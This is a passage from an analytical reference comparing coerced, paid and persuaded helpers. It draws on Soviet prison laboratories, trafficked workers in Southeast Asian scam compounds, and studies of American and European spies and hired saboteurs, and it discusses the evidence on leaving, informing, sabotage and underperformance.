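Imprisoned Soviet engineers are the strongest evidence that coercion can produce more than crude labour. Gregory notes that the Gulag kept some elite scientists and engineers in special research facilities. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, whom the secret police arrested in 1937, led a team of prisoners that designed the Tu-2 bomber. Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space programme, joined that team after a spell in a gold-mining camp. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn worked in a prison laboratory near Moscow and set his novel *The First Circle* there.

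The engineers' alternative to designing aircraft was a mine or a logging camp. Instructions of 1939 listed transfer to "general work" as a punishment for specialists and office staff, and everyone knew that people did not last long in the forests. This reference counts the engineers as coerced because the state had created the alternative that made the laboratory attractive. But few of the day-to-day pressures on them can have resembled a gang driver's. They had warmth, food and interesting work, and the threat of going back to the camps was distant.

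Borodkin and Ertz give examples of rewards for useful engineers at Norilsk. In May 1942 a prisoner named Gayevsky proposed an improvement that saved the works 185,100 roubles. He received 100 roubles, a note in his file and the right to eat engineers' meals, which seem to have mattered more to him than the money. Another prisoner modernised processes in the chemical laboratory, and the authorities cut his sentence by six months and later by a year.

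Fear of losing an engineer's place could push a prisoner to do even creative work that no one had ordered, because he had to look useful to keep the place and a good idea was the best way to do so. People usually doubt that threats can produce creative work for a reason that applies to Gayevsky: nobody could have punished him for failing to have his idea, since nobody else knew that it was possible. Professional pride may have moved him as well, and so may a wartime wish to beat Germany. The record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

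Engineering results were also easier to check than an informant's report. The state could see whether a bomber flew or a new process saved money without knowing how hard the engineers had thought. But an engineer could still hold back by saying something was impossible, and his superiors might never find out.

The system looks better than it was because the laboratories that produced a bomber became well known, while the engineers who achieved nothing and went back to the mines left fewer traces. Most specialists never reached such a laboratory. In 1940 Beria complained that Norilsk was using only 623 of its 1,200 specialist prisoners in their own fields, and when the war began in 1941 the camp removed prisoners from management posts. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the camp's prisoners did ordinary work.

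The fair comparison is between what prisoners designed and what the same people would have designed as free employees. Tupolev was already the country's leading aircraft designer before his arrest, and Korolev designed no rockets while he was mining gold as a prisoner. Both men worked for the Soviet state for decades after their release, but this is weak evidence of conviction because the state was the only employer in the country.

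## Trafficked workers in online scam compounds

Criminal gangs in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos hold large numbers of people in guarded compounds and make them defraud strangers online. Like the engineers in Soviet prison laboratories, many of these workers are educated and work at a desk. But scam workers spend all day writing to people in other countries, which gives them a possible way to call for help.

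In a common version of the fraud, the worker poses online as a wealthy or attractive stranger, wins someone's trust, and persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Other workers run sham gambling sites or impersonate officials.

### How many people

In August 2023 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia "may be held" and forced to run scams, according to UN News' *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality across SE Asia*. More recent estimates centre on 300,000, which OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026) gives as the minimum size of the whole scam workforce, drawn from 66 countries.

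Nobody seems to know what share of the workers in scam compounds the gangs are holding against their will. The Brussels Times' *EU, UN raise alarm as human trafficking fuels $37b cyber scam profits* cites UN estimates that more than 300,000 people are being forced to commit online crime in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) gives up to 300,000 workers, "many" of them deceived by fake job adverts. The workforce includes managers and people who knew what they were joining, so 300,000 isn't a count of coerced workers.

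The UN's migration agency assisted just over 3,500 victims between 2022 and 2025, according to Associated Press' *Criminal gangs increasingly lure people to work in online scam centers* (2026). That is about one victim for every 86 people in the estimated workforce, and the true proportion is lower because the workforce changes over time.

### From a job offer to a debt

OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors in 2025 and reviewed accounts from several dozen others. Nearly three-quarters of the 19 had found the job through somebody they trusted, such as a friend, relative or colleague, and 79 per cent had never heard of scam compounds. Recruiters deceived them with offers of ordinary work in offices, restaurants or computing, and the coercion began when they arrived.

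Managers usually took workers' passports, and often their phones. Some workers did not see a contract until they were inside the compound. A Bangladeshi man had to sign one requiring him to make $200,000 for the company in 18 months. Workers also owed money for their recruitment and living costs, and fines for small infractions or missed targets added to the debt.

Gangs also sell workers to each other. In *I Was Someone Else’s Property*, a 2025 study by the human rights organisation Amnesty International, 32 of 58 survivors said that managers had sold them or threatened to sell them, or that they had seen others sold. One of the 58, an 18-year-old Thai woman called Lisa, passed through seven compounds in 11 months.

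A gang loses money when a worker it could have sold or ransomed dies, as an American slaveholder did when an enslaved person died, but this has not kept the workers safe. In September 2025 a Chinese court convicted traffickers of killing ten people who had disobeyed or tried to escape from compounds in Kokang, Myanmar.

### Quotas and commission

Survivors told OHCHR that they worked 16 hours or more a day and had sales targets. Managers fined or beat people who missed their targets, sometimes in front of colleagues at a morning assembly, and withheld food. One group ate so little for two or three weeks that they "could not even stand". Gulag managers found that prisoners could do less work when their rations were cut, and hunger presumably has the same effect on people working at keyboards.

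Most survivors also received some wages, though none received everything the recruiter had promised. Gulag prisoners after 1950 likewise earned wages under guard. Workers who brought in money could earn bonuses, but these were often worth little. *Characterizing Scam-Driven Human Trafficking Across Chinese Borders and Online Community Responses* (2026), a study of posts on the Chinese social platform RedNote, quotes a contracted worker who "earned money from the compound and spent it in the compound", and describes sites with casinos, banks and supermarkets.

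Some rewards were crimes against other captives. A Brazilian survivor told Amnesty that her manager had invited successful scammers to rape her as a prize.

Managers also offered money for new recruits. One survivor heard of $300 to $500 per recruit, another of up to $2,000, and a third learned that he could leave only if he found two people to take his place. Anyone who accepts has committed a crime, which may make him afraid to go to the police or return home, much as the Lord's Resistance Army forced abductees to kill so that they would be afraid to return.

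### What the workers produce

OHCHR cites an estimate that the scam industry in the Mekong region takes more than $43.8 billion a year, or about $146,000 for each of 300,000 workers. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime puts profits across Southeast Asia at between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023, which would be $60,000 to $123,000 per worker. These averages are crude because both the totals and the number of workers are uncertain, but they are large for workers who may receive almost nothing.

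Targets can be much higher. A Thai survivor reported one of $9,500 a day. If all 300,000 workers had met that target, the industry would have taken in about $1 trillion a year. Unless it applied to a whole team, it must have been far beyond what most people could do. A worker with such a target will miss it however hard he tries, and the fines will keep him in debt.

The averages show that the business as a whole is productive, but not that threats make it so, because they combine trafficked workers with willing ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how much money each group brings in.

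Still, gangs do get persuasive work out of frightened people, which is unexpected given Fenoaltea's distinction between effort and care. This may be partly because the gangs have reduced the care each worker needs to take. They supply guides and scripts, and increasingly use AI to write and translate messages. One expert told OHCHR that many survivors "don't even know how to use a phone", although 11 of OHCHR's own 19 interviewees had a degree.

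Contacting many people also helps the gang, because clumsy messages matter little when only a few people need to believe them. In TV47's *Myanmar compound scam*, a Kenyan survivor says that managers gave him 50 phone numbers every day and that he talked to more than 1,000 people a day.

### Warning the people they defraud

A worker who wanted to sabotage a scam could tell the target that it was one. There seems to be no published count of how often this happens. The survivor studies mostly cover how people entered the compounds, what happened to them there and how the authorities treated them afterwards.

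Successful warnings would be hard to count anyway. Suppose a worker approaches 1,500 people in a month, three of whom would normally pay. If he secretly warns one of the three, two pay, and his manager sees what looks like an ordinary bad month. The person he warned has lost nothing, so they have little reason to call the police. They may just stop replying, as most of the people he approaches do.

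But even if nobody detected a worker's warning to a victim, managers would punish him if it made him miss his quota. Survivors also described being watched at their desks and not knowing whom they could trust. These conditions would discourage warnings, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that workers are loyal, and only slightly better evidence that few dare to warn anyone.

### Getting out

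Some people escape the compounds, some are released by the operators or the authorities, and others pay to leave, which still makes money for the gang. Two of OHCHR's survivors had to pay "bills" of more than $3,000 and $4,500, supposedly for their recruitment and living costs. Gangs asked other families for ransoms of $30,000, and reportedly as much as $100,000.

Escape is dangerous. Survivors had seen people fall to their deaths from balconies and roofs. A Vietnamese woman said that managers beat her sister and locked her up without food for seven days after a failed attempt to get out.

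People have sometimes left the compounds in large groups. In February 2025, about 7,000 people left compounds on the Thailand-Myanmar border in just over two weeks. In October, more than 1,000 reportedly left the KK Park compound in a single day. Cambodia began a national crackdown in July 2025, and Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) estimates that thousands of people, and possibly many more, escaped or were released there between December 2025 and April 2026. Amnesty documented mass escapes or releases at 16 compounds, and at seven of them nobody reported seeing any police.

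These numbers can't give an escape rate because nobody has a list of the people who entered the compounds. The Lord's Resistance Army survey used household lists, but the scam workers come from dozens of countries, and their families may not know where they are.

The treatment of people who leave also helps to keep others inside. Managers tell workers that they will face criminal or immigration penalties if they go. These warnings are often accurate, whereas commanders of the Lord's Resistance Army exaggerated the hostility that awaited deserters. Cambodian authorities treated people who got out as illegal migrants, detained them and made them pay for overstaying their visas. Some had to borrow the money. Others faced criminal charges at home for frauds they had committed under threat.

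Seventy per cent of the survivors in OHCHR's survey wanted to migrate again. A Bangladeshi survivor said a former colleague from Uganda was homeless and out of work, and had thought of going back to the compound because he could at least eat there. In Freedom Collaborative's *Cyber-scam returnees face a renewed risk of trafficking without reintegration support*, aid workers from East Africa describe returnees as isolated, ashamed and unsure whether anyone regards them as victims.

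### Getting word out

One June, a man inside a compound in the Golden Triangle, a border region that includes part of Laos, emailed the *WIRED* reporter Andy Greenberg. According to Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound*, the man had already written to many other newsrooms, human rights groups and law enforcement agencies, but only Greenberg replied.

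The man was Mohammad Muzahir, from Kashmir. Cybercrime Magazine's *Scam Compound Trafficking Victim To Cybercrime Whistleblower* (2026) says that he accepted what he thought was an IT job at $1,700 a month and worked 15-hour shifts after his passport disappeared. Over several months he sent Greenberg scripts, photographs, enough detail to draw a chart of the office hierarchy, and 100 minutes of recordings in which he scrolled through the compound's internal chats. *WIRED* turned the recordings into about 4,000 pages of conversations between workers and bosses. Muzahir later escaped and went home to India.

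The awards page's claim that nobody had previously acted as a live source from inside a compound seems too strong. FlowingData, a website about data graphics, describes Neo Lu, whose captors put him to work as an accountant after he begged them to free him. While still inside, he sent the *New York Times* hundreds of pages of financial records.

Both men did as they were told for months and seemed obedient to their captors. Lu could leak the accounts because keeping them was his job. A gang that gives a captive skilled work may also have to give him information that could damage the gang. A prisoner digging a canal is less likely to need such information.

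Others have contacted rights groups. In early 2026 a man Amnesty calls Gabe wrote to it from a compound near Poipet, in western Cambodia, and sent photographs that let its researchers find the building. He also sent pictures of a colleague, Winta, handcuffed to a chair. Ten days into her punishment, the managers drove her and others to the edge of the town and left them there. Police came, photographed the workers, and said they would take them back to the compound if the workers did not leave the area. Winta, who had no passport, called the consular services of several countries, but none answered.

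Reporting is worth the risk only if it is likely enough to end the threat. Survivors told OHCHR that they had watched police officers enter the compounds, often to collect payments, and that managers boasted of paying the police. A worker who has seen this has good reason to think a complaint to the local police will reach her manager.

The danger that informers pose to a gang depends on who receives their reports. Suppose a compound holds 5,000 people, one in 100 gets a report out each year, and each report has a 1 per cent chance of closing the compound. The fifty reports then give about a 40 per cent chance of closure. If each report has only a 0.1 per cent chance, the figure falls to about 5 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because they treat the reports as independent, and fifty complaints to a police station that the gang pays may be no more likely to close the compound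 than one.

SOE staff in London received Lauwers's warnings in 1942 and explained them away, although they wanted their agents to survive. Some officials who hear about the scam compounds have a financial interest in doing nothing.

### Willing recruits and trafficked ones

OHCHR believes that recruiters deceived most of the workforce about the job or the conditions, but some people went in knowingly. Survivors had met colleagues who chose to work in scams because they needed the money. A man from Myanmar, in hiding after joining protests against the military government, took a job in a compound after learning what it was, because he saw no other option. Another person went in to try to rescue a relative.

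Many of those who came willingly could not leave. They reported the same violence as the others, and managers refused to let some of them go even at the end of their contracts. This reference counts them as coerced helpers from the point when refusing to work would bring a beating. A police officer who asks only how someone came to the compound will therefore wrongly conclude that many of them were not coerced.

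Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. A willing scammer has an obvious reason to claim that traffickers tricked him. A trafficked worker may have recruited friends for a bounty or, like one Bangladeshi survivor, beaten colleagues on a manager's orders. Some trafficked workers hide what happened out of shame. One survivor said that a police translator had told him to write that nobody had beaten him. Refusing rescue doesn't settle whether someone was coerced, either. A rescued Kenyan told Talk Africa that some newly arrived compatriots had chosen to stay behind, but he did not say whether they hoped to earn money, were in debt, or did not yet know where they were.

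Authorities have mostly decided doubtful cases against the workers. Between September 2022 and December 2024, officials removed 6,364 people from the Golden Triangle economic zone in Laos and formally recognised 25 of them as victims of trafficking. Even if only one in ten had been a victim, the screening would have missed 96 per cent of the victims. Amnesty judged that all 73 survivors it interviewed in 2025 and 2026 met the international definition of trafficking, under which a person's consent doesn't count if the traffickers used force or deception. Cambodia had recognised none of the 73 as victims.

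Amnesty's interviewees are not a random sample, since a willing scammer who did well has no reason to talk to a human rights organisation. Their accounts show that screening fails people with strong claims to be victims, but not that every worker is one. Deporting someone as an illegal migrant is presumably much less work than investigating who brought him there. Courts sometimes correct this later, as in July 2025, when a Thai court cleared eight former scam workers of charges that included human trafficking and cybercrime.

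### How the compounds have survived

Workers have been alerting people outside for years, and the compounds are still running. In August 2022 Cambodian authorities investigated a compound in the town of Chrey Thum after a mass escape in which a young man died. The compound was still holding people in early 2026, when managers told Winta and others that the police were coming and drove them across the country to the site near Poipet. Survivors elsewhere described similar moves. At another compound, managers warned workers not to hang their washing outside when police were due.

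The Cambodian government says it has closed more than 250 scam centres and deported 13,039 foreigners. Amnesty identified 86 compounds and found evidence at only 24 of them that the authorities had entered, and reports of abuse continued afterwards at three or more of those 24. Amnesty accepts that the authorities probably acted at some places it could not check.

Gangs can also replace the people they lose. Jay Kritiya, who coordinates a network of groups that help trafficking victims, told Fortune (2025) that rescuing workers was pointless without arresting the people behind the compounds, because "they can get more victims". The Lord's Resistance Army also survived by replacing its losses, but scam recruiters need only a job advert or a friend of a friend to do so. Some operations can reportedly move within 24 hours.

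Information has hurt the gangs more when it reached a government they did not pay. Cambodian police had long known about scams on Bokor mountain, according to Amnesty, but acted only after the death of a South Korean man there became international news. South Korea then imposed sanctions on 15 people and 132 entities. In October 2025 the United States seized $14 billion in bitcoin in a case against Chen Zhi, the businessman behind Cambodia's Prince Holding Group, and Cambodia later arrested and deported him. It is unclear how much these cases relied on information from workers, rather than from fraud victims, bereaved families and investigators tracing the money.

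In July 2026 Amy Pope, head of the UN's migration agency, said the agency was seeing many more trafficking cases from the scam industry. That could mean the gangs are trafficking more people, or that more of their captives are getting out and asking for help.

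## Paid and persuaded helpers

Paid and persuaded helpers also let down the people they work for. Employees quit, accomplices confess, and hired criminals take the deposit and disappear. People escape from scam compounds and sometimes leak documents from them, but the threats may not be the only reason. Coerced helpers look less reliable than they are when compared with helpers who never fail.

Espionage offers some of the best records of willing helpers. Spies work in secret, often for years, out of conviction, fear or a desire for money, and governments study the ones they catch.

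### Americans who spied

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who spied or tried to, grouped by when they began. It uses a database that a US Defense Department research centre keeps. The payment row below covers only the 172 people whose payment is known.

| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
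| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Received no payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

About half of the 209 spied mainly for money. A quarter spied mainly from divided loyalties, by which Herbig means putting another country or cause before the United States. These groups are the closest match to paid and persuaded helpers, although many who wanted money never got any. Coercion was the main motive for only five people and a lesser motive for six others.

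Herbig gives two reasons why coercion declined. The Soviet bloc could no longer threaten people's relatives in Eastern Europe after the Berlin Wall fell, and blackmail over homosexuality became less effective as attitudes changed. But the Wall fell in November 1989, too late to explain why nobody who began spying in the 1980s did so mainly under coercion.

About a quarter of the 209 were stopped before they passed on anything. The share was highest in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and usually failed. Volunteers most often contacted a foreign embassy, even though the press had reported that the FBI watched the entrances. Others dealt with FBI agents posing as foreign officials. Brian Orr, a computer engineer who had worked on the network that controls US military satellites, sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000 to an agent he believed represented China.

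These people failed because they were clumsy, not because they were reluctant. Devoted helpers get caught too, so getting caught isn't one of the four failures covered in this reference, but the principal still loses the helper.

People can also become informers after they are arrested. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman in Louisiana, collected secrets for a Chinese contact and paid his friend James Fondren, a former air force officer, $800 to $1,500 for each report. The FBI found Kuo's name in another suspect's address book and arrested him in 2008. A court later cut his sentence from 15 years and 8 months to 5 years, partly because he had cooperated fully in the case against Fondren.

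Willing helpers invent things, as frightened informants do. Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Shabaan Shabaan offered Iraqi intelligence the names of all the American spies in the country. He had no such list and no way of getting one.

A paid spy's spending can give him away. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985 and was caught nine years later, earned less than $70,000 a year. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in the CIA's own journal, reports that he paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove to work in a $40,000 Jaguar.

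### What a list of caught spies leaves out

These percentages are not failure rates, because the database leaves out most people who informed on a foreign principal at the outset. If a foreign service offers a clerk money and she tells her employer, she has committed no crime and does not enter the database. The closest it comes to counting informers is in the known methods of detection, where confessions make up about 9 per cent of the mentions and tips about 28 per cent. But the tips could have come from anyone who knew or suspected something, such as a wife or a colleague.

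The list also leaves out spies who haven't been caught, which distorts comparisons between motives. Suppose 100 people spy for money and 100 from conviction, and the authorities catch half of the first group, because of their spending, and a tenth of the second. The list would then contain 50 paid spies and 10 persuaded ones. Money would look five times as common a motive as conviction, and nobody could tell from the list that the persuaded spies were much safer to employ.

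Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers heartening for counterespionage. That may be right, but some of the fall was inevitable. Somebody who started in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015. The authorities had at least 36 years to find the people who started before 1980, and some of them were discovered only after 2008. Long-serving spies who began in the 1990s or later may still be spying.

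The most recent group also has a different mix of offenders. Classic espionage (passing controlled national security information to a foreign government) accounts for 78 per cent of it, compared with 94 per cent of the earliest group. The rest includes people who leaked to the press and a 72-year-old physics professor who let graduate students from China and Iran work on an air force drone contract but was not an agent in the sense that Ames was.

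The same 209 people provide a rough failure rate if we treat the United States government as the principal. Most of them were its employees, soldiers or contractors, so they were paid helpers who betrayed it. More than four million Americans held security clearances in 2015 alone. Even if all 209 had held one, which is an overestimate, and the true number of spies were ten times higher, fewer than one cleared person in 1,900 would have spied during those 67 years.

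That rate is tiny, which suggests that paid helpers can be very reliable about not working for an enemy. But the government vets these people, the work is legal, and they have pensions to lose. A gang or a foreign spy service can't offer such terms, so its paid helpers are probably much less loyal. The rate also doesn't measure slacking.

### Europeans convicted of spying

The Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 people convicted of espionage in 20 European countries between 2008 and 2024. According to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, 47 of them had links to Russia, and more than half had received money. The number paid was 41, according to Breached.company, a cybersecurity website that summarises the study.

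Each summary reports that some spies were coerced, but none gives a number. Nordic Defence Sector reports that motives included pressure, money, ideology and resentment of an employer, and that the researchers found no case of blackmail over drink or drugs.

Breached.company mentions an Estonian officer, evidently Deniss Metsavas, whom the Russians coerced with a fabricated rape allegation. He passed military secrets to Russia for about a decade before his arrest in 2018, and his handlers also paid him. His case suggests that a coerced agent can remain useful for years, but it is a single case, and he may have come to depend on the money as well as fearing the allegation.

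Counting convictions also introduces distortions. Estonia has 19 of the 70 convictions, more than twice as many as Germany, which has over 60 times its population. Some governments avoid trials because a trial can reveal further secrets. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (2022) earlier examined 62 known cases from 2010 to 2021, 42 of which had led to convictions, and one of its researchers called those "the tip of an iceberg".

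A helper's motive can also change. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar, told Science Norway that some people in Ukraine first carry out actions they believe have nothing to do with Russian intelligence. Handlers can then use those actions against them. A database that records one main motive might list such a person as deceived, paid or coerced, depending on the period the researcher examined.

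### A bribe at Tesla

In July 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov contacted a Russian-speaking employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada. He flew over and took the employee and some colleagues to Lake Tahoe. According to the FBI's complaint, he then offered the employee $500,000, later raised to $1 million, to install malicious software on the company's network so that Kriuchkov's group could steal data and demand a ransom.

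The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. He kept meeting Kriuchkov while agents listened, and in August they arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty the following year and was sentenced to the roughly ten months he had already spent in custody.

The employee's choice looks different from that of a bank clerk whose family is at gunpoint. He could say no and be exactly where he was before. Ignoring the question of principle, he gains by accepting only if

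b > k + qF

where b is the bribe, k is what the act costs him in conscience and effort, q is the chance of getting caught, and F is the loss if he is. If the bribe is $1 million, k is worth $100,000 to him and prison and disgrace are worth $5 million, he should refuse unless the chance of getting caught is below 18 per cent. And if he refuses, reporting the offer costs him little and may please his employer.

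Offers are dangerous for the principal in a way that threats are not, because people who receive offers are freer to report them. If ten employees each receive an offer and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 per cent. The Ulster Bank official who told his manager about the gang also informed, but he had to do it secretly while his partner was in the boot of a car.

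Kriuchkov tried to reassure the employee by saying that his group had done this at other companies, and that the insider from its oldest job, three and a half years earlier, still worked at the company he had helped attack. He might have been lying to recruit the employee. If he wasn't, the Tesla case is a poor guide to how reliable bribed insiders are. The public hears about employees who report a bribe, but when one takes it and keeps quiet, the company sees a ransomware attack and may never learn that anyone inside helped.

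### Saboteurs hired online

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has hired people in other European countries to photograph military transports, start fires and do other small jobs, often through messaging apps. *Russia's low-level agents*, a study of 145 of them from 2022 to 2025, describes them as cheap and plentiful, and mostly men in their mid-thirties. Some are deceived as well as paid. According to bb.lv's *Spies, just spies everywhere* (2026), Elina Elveborg Lindskog, a co-author of the Swedish study, observed that such people may not know who they are passing information to.

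In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a young British man who had contacted Russia's Wagner group on Telegram, organised them. One of the men broadcast the fire live on his phone. In messages that emerged at the trial, Earl's contact complained that Earl had gone ahead without approval, making it impossible to pay for the job. Earl received 17 years in prison.

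That May, a Ukrainian teenager planted an incendiary device in an IKEA shop in Vilnius for a promised €10,000 and a BMW. Lithuanian police arrested him on his way to another job in Latvia.

In both cases the helper did what the principal wanted and the police caught him afterwards, much as many tiger kidnappings went wrong for the gang only after the handover. Earl's men were willing but careless. A more professional crew might have cost far more, and Russia seems not to have thought it worth the money. Lindskog told Nordic Defence Sector that the people behind these jobs do not care whether such helpers get caught. Using disposable helpers works because a man who knows only a Telegram handle can tell the police little, and because a botched fire still makes the news. It would not work for a principal who needs to use the same people again soon or to keep the job secret.

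The ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counted 151 Russia-linked incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. Its latest update added 41, including 29 older incidents that it had only just identified, so any figure for the most recent year is likely to rise.

A count of incidents can't give a failure rate for hired saboteurs, because it misses some failures and some successes. It includes plots that the police stopped, but rarely recruits who took an advance and did nothing, or people who read the offer and blocked the sender. It also leaves out successful attacks that nobody traced to Russia, such as a small fire that seemed ordinary.

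### Helpers who believe

The longest-serving willing agents tend to be people who believed that what they were doing was right. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years, and Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn did so for three decades. Kim Philby, of Britain's MI6, spied for the Soviet Union for nearly thirty years. None of them took a salary for it. Burkett notes that Montes and Philby both did well in the jobs they were betraying. Montes won several awards for her analysis, and Philby came close to heading MI6.

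A persuaded helper can stay loyal long after the work ends. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal in New Jersey, borrowed secret documents from its library between 1979 and 1985 so that an Israeli official could photograph them in his basement. He took no money. The arrangement ended when the official fled the country after another of his agents, Jonathan Pollard, was caught. When the FBI questioned Kadish in 2008, he was in his eighties. He telephoned the former official, who told him to lie, and at first he did, although nobody had threatened or paid him in the 23 years since the arrangement ended.

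These cases are famous partly because they lasted so long. Biographers don't write about believers who lost their nerve after passing one document. Hempel's survey of Stasi informants is a better guide to ordinary believers. Even among informants who cited moral duty, handlers rated 13.8 per cent poor on initiative.

Initiative has its own risks, because a believer will depart from his instructions when he thinks the cause requires it. Several of Herbig's 209 thought they were helping the United States or its allies. Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon official, shared information because he hoped to prevent a war between Israel and Iran. Gary Maziarz passed classified intelligence to counter-terrorism colleagues who had no clearance to see it. Both men broke their employer's rules out of the concern for national security that it had wanted in its staff.

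### Believers who turn

Whittaker Chambers, an American communist, carried documents from officials in Washington to Soviet intelligence in the 1930s. He broke with the party in 1938, after Stalin's purges shook his faith, and hid some of the documents to protect himself. In September 1939, days after the Soviet Union made its pact with Nazi Germany, he told a senior State Department official about the network. His information was accurate, but the government did very little about it for years, just as London did not act on Lauwers's warnings.

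Elizabeth Bentley did the Soviets more damage. She had also joined the communists out of conviction, and ran a large group of sources in Washington after her lover and handler, Jacob Golos, died in 1943. Soviet officers then took the sources away from her. In 1945 she went to the FBI and named dozens of people. Philby, who also spied out of conviction, soon told Moscow, which limited the damage by ordering its officers to stop meeting their agents.

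Neither Chambers nor Bentley turned under threat of arrest. Chambers's case fits the idea that persuaded helpers stay only while they remain persuaded, so a principal can lose them by changing its policy. Bentley's motives are less clear, because she had lost Golos and her position and feared both the FBI and the Soviets. Both knew a great deal by the time they left because their superiors had trusted them. By contrast, a principal tells a coerced helper as little as it can, which limits what the helper can give away.

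How often believers turn is unknown. Communist parties lost very large numbers of members in the 1930s and 1940s, most of whom simply stopped attending meetings. But they were not secret agents, and an agent who quietly gives up seldom leaves a record outside his service's files.

### What agents want from their handlers

Intelligence officers know the traditional list of money, ideology, compromise and ego as MICE. Burkett argues that the list is out of date because it trains officers to look for weaknesses and control people through them.

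He writes that people forced into spying are often angry and resentful, and "only willing to do just enough" to avoid punishment. They also have chances to double-cross or attack an officer who meets them abroad. CIA training discourages coercing people into spying.

Burkett thinks relying on money is a mistake too. He quotes Christopher Felix, who ran operations after the Second World War and often saw American officers cut off an agent's funds to enforce discipline. Felix thought this turned the agent into a pensioner and often produced highly unreliable information. The OSS, the CIA's wartime predecessor, had told its officers in capital letters not to try to buy people.

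Individual cases suggest that many agents wanted something from their handlers besides pay. Ames walked into the Soviet embassy planning a single sale for $50,000. The KGB officer Victor Cherkashin paid him and then talked about how to keep him safe, and Ames wrote out the names of nearly all the CIA's Soviet agents. He later said the money mattered because it showed he was not a failure. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who spied for the CIA in the 1950s, needed money to support a wife and a mistress, but Burkett believes he also stayed because his handler reminded him of his older brother. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, a former intelligence officer recalls praying with a religious agent from a country that did not permit religion.

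These accounts come mostly from handlers, who like to think that agents valued them, and from spies explaining themselves after arrest. Herbig warns that captured spies tend to view their past intentions generously. A spy who took money for information that got his colleagues killed may prefer to talk about his self-esteem.

Even well-treated agents wear out. Burkett says a number of agents burn out, break down or decide that they cannot go on, and that officers often have to suspend contact because an agent is making too many mistakes. He gives no figures, but these agents quit or performed poorly even though nobody had threatened them.

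Burkett recommends replacing MICE with six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof (copying what others do). The evidence for them comes largely from everyday persuasion. In one of Cialdini's anecdotes, he declines to buy a five-dollar circus ticket from a Boy Scout, then buys two chocolate bars he doesn't want. Getting someone to commit treason for ten years is very different, and Burkett doesn't compare agents handled using MICE with agents handled using Cialdini's principles.

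One of his examples is a case of coercion. He says that Chinese and North Korean captors got American airmen to confess falsely to germ warfare without threats or torture, by having them write down small criticisms of the United States and then defend them. But the researcher he cites, Albert Biderman, is best known for a chart of the coercive methods those captors used, which included isolation, exhaustion and threats. The written admissions may well have helped too, as the Stasi's handwritten pledges may have.

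Burkett's low opinion of coerced agents matches Hempel's ratings. The two men worked for opposing services, so neither is likely to have borrowed the view from the other. But Burkett's opinion also reflects the CIA's circumstances. He accepts that the FBI and the police regularly press informants into cooperating, because they can make them choose between helping and going to jail. A CIA officer abroad cannot threaten jail, and may himself be breaking the law by holding the meeting.

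## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Burkett's contrast between detectives and officers abroad suggests that threats work better for some principals than for others. The table compares the cases on features that might explain why. "Safe to tell" means that the helper could reach someone who could act without exposing him. The last five columns give the best figure for each failure and any comparison group.

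| Case | Threat | Duration | Could the principal check the work? | Anyone safe to tell? | Leaving | Informing | Sabotage | Underperformance | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi informants under pressure | Exposure, prosecution | Typically 6–10 years | Poorly | Hardly anyone | Unknown (6% of those who felt forced wanted to stop) | 5% rated poor on secrecy | Unknown | 27% rated poor on initiative | Informants with other motives |
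| Police informants | Prison | One statement to several years | Poorly | Sometimes a lawyer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (proven lies, but no rate) | Only in an experiment |
| Captured radio operators | Execution | Months to over 4 years | Mostly | Their own service | 1 of 5 tried to escape | 3 of 5 tried to warn | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Employees in tiger kidnappings | Death of a relative | A day or less | Yes | Usually employer and police | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
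| Forced bomb drivers, UK and Ireland | Death of family or driver | Hours | Yes | People at the target | At least 1 of 7 dumped the bomb elsewhere | 4 of 7 warned or tried to | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Businesses paying protection money | Arson, murder | Years | Yes | Sometimes police | Unknown | Well under 10% of extortions investigated (Mexico) | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| LRA abductees | Beating, death | 9 months on average | Partly | Nobody inside | About 75% of those it tried to keep | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Only between age groups |
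| Soviet soldiers | Arrest, execution | Up to 4 years | Partly | Nobody | Prisoners 3.7% of recorded cases, against 20.2% in a barely policed division | Unknown | Unknown | Bravery medals 0.7 points rarer among men from repressed places | Less threatened soldiers |
| Enslaved cotton workers | Whipping | Life | Yes | Nobody | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps none (output about 35% above free farms, disputed) | Free farmers, who avoided gang work |
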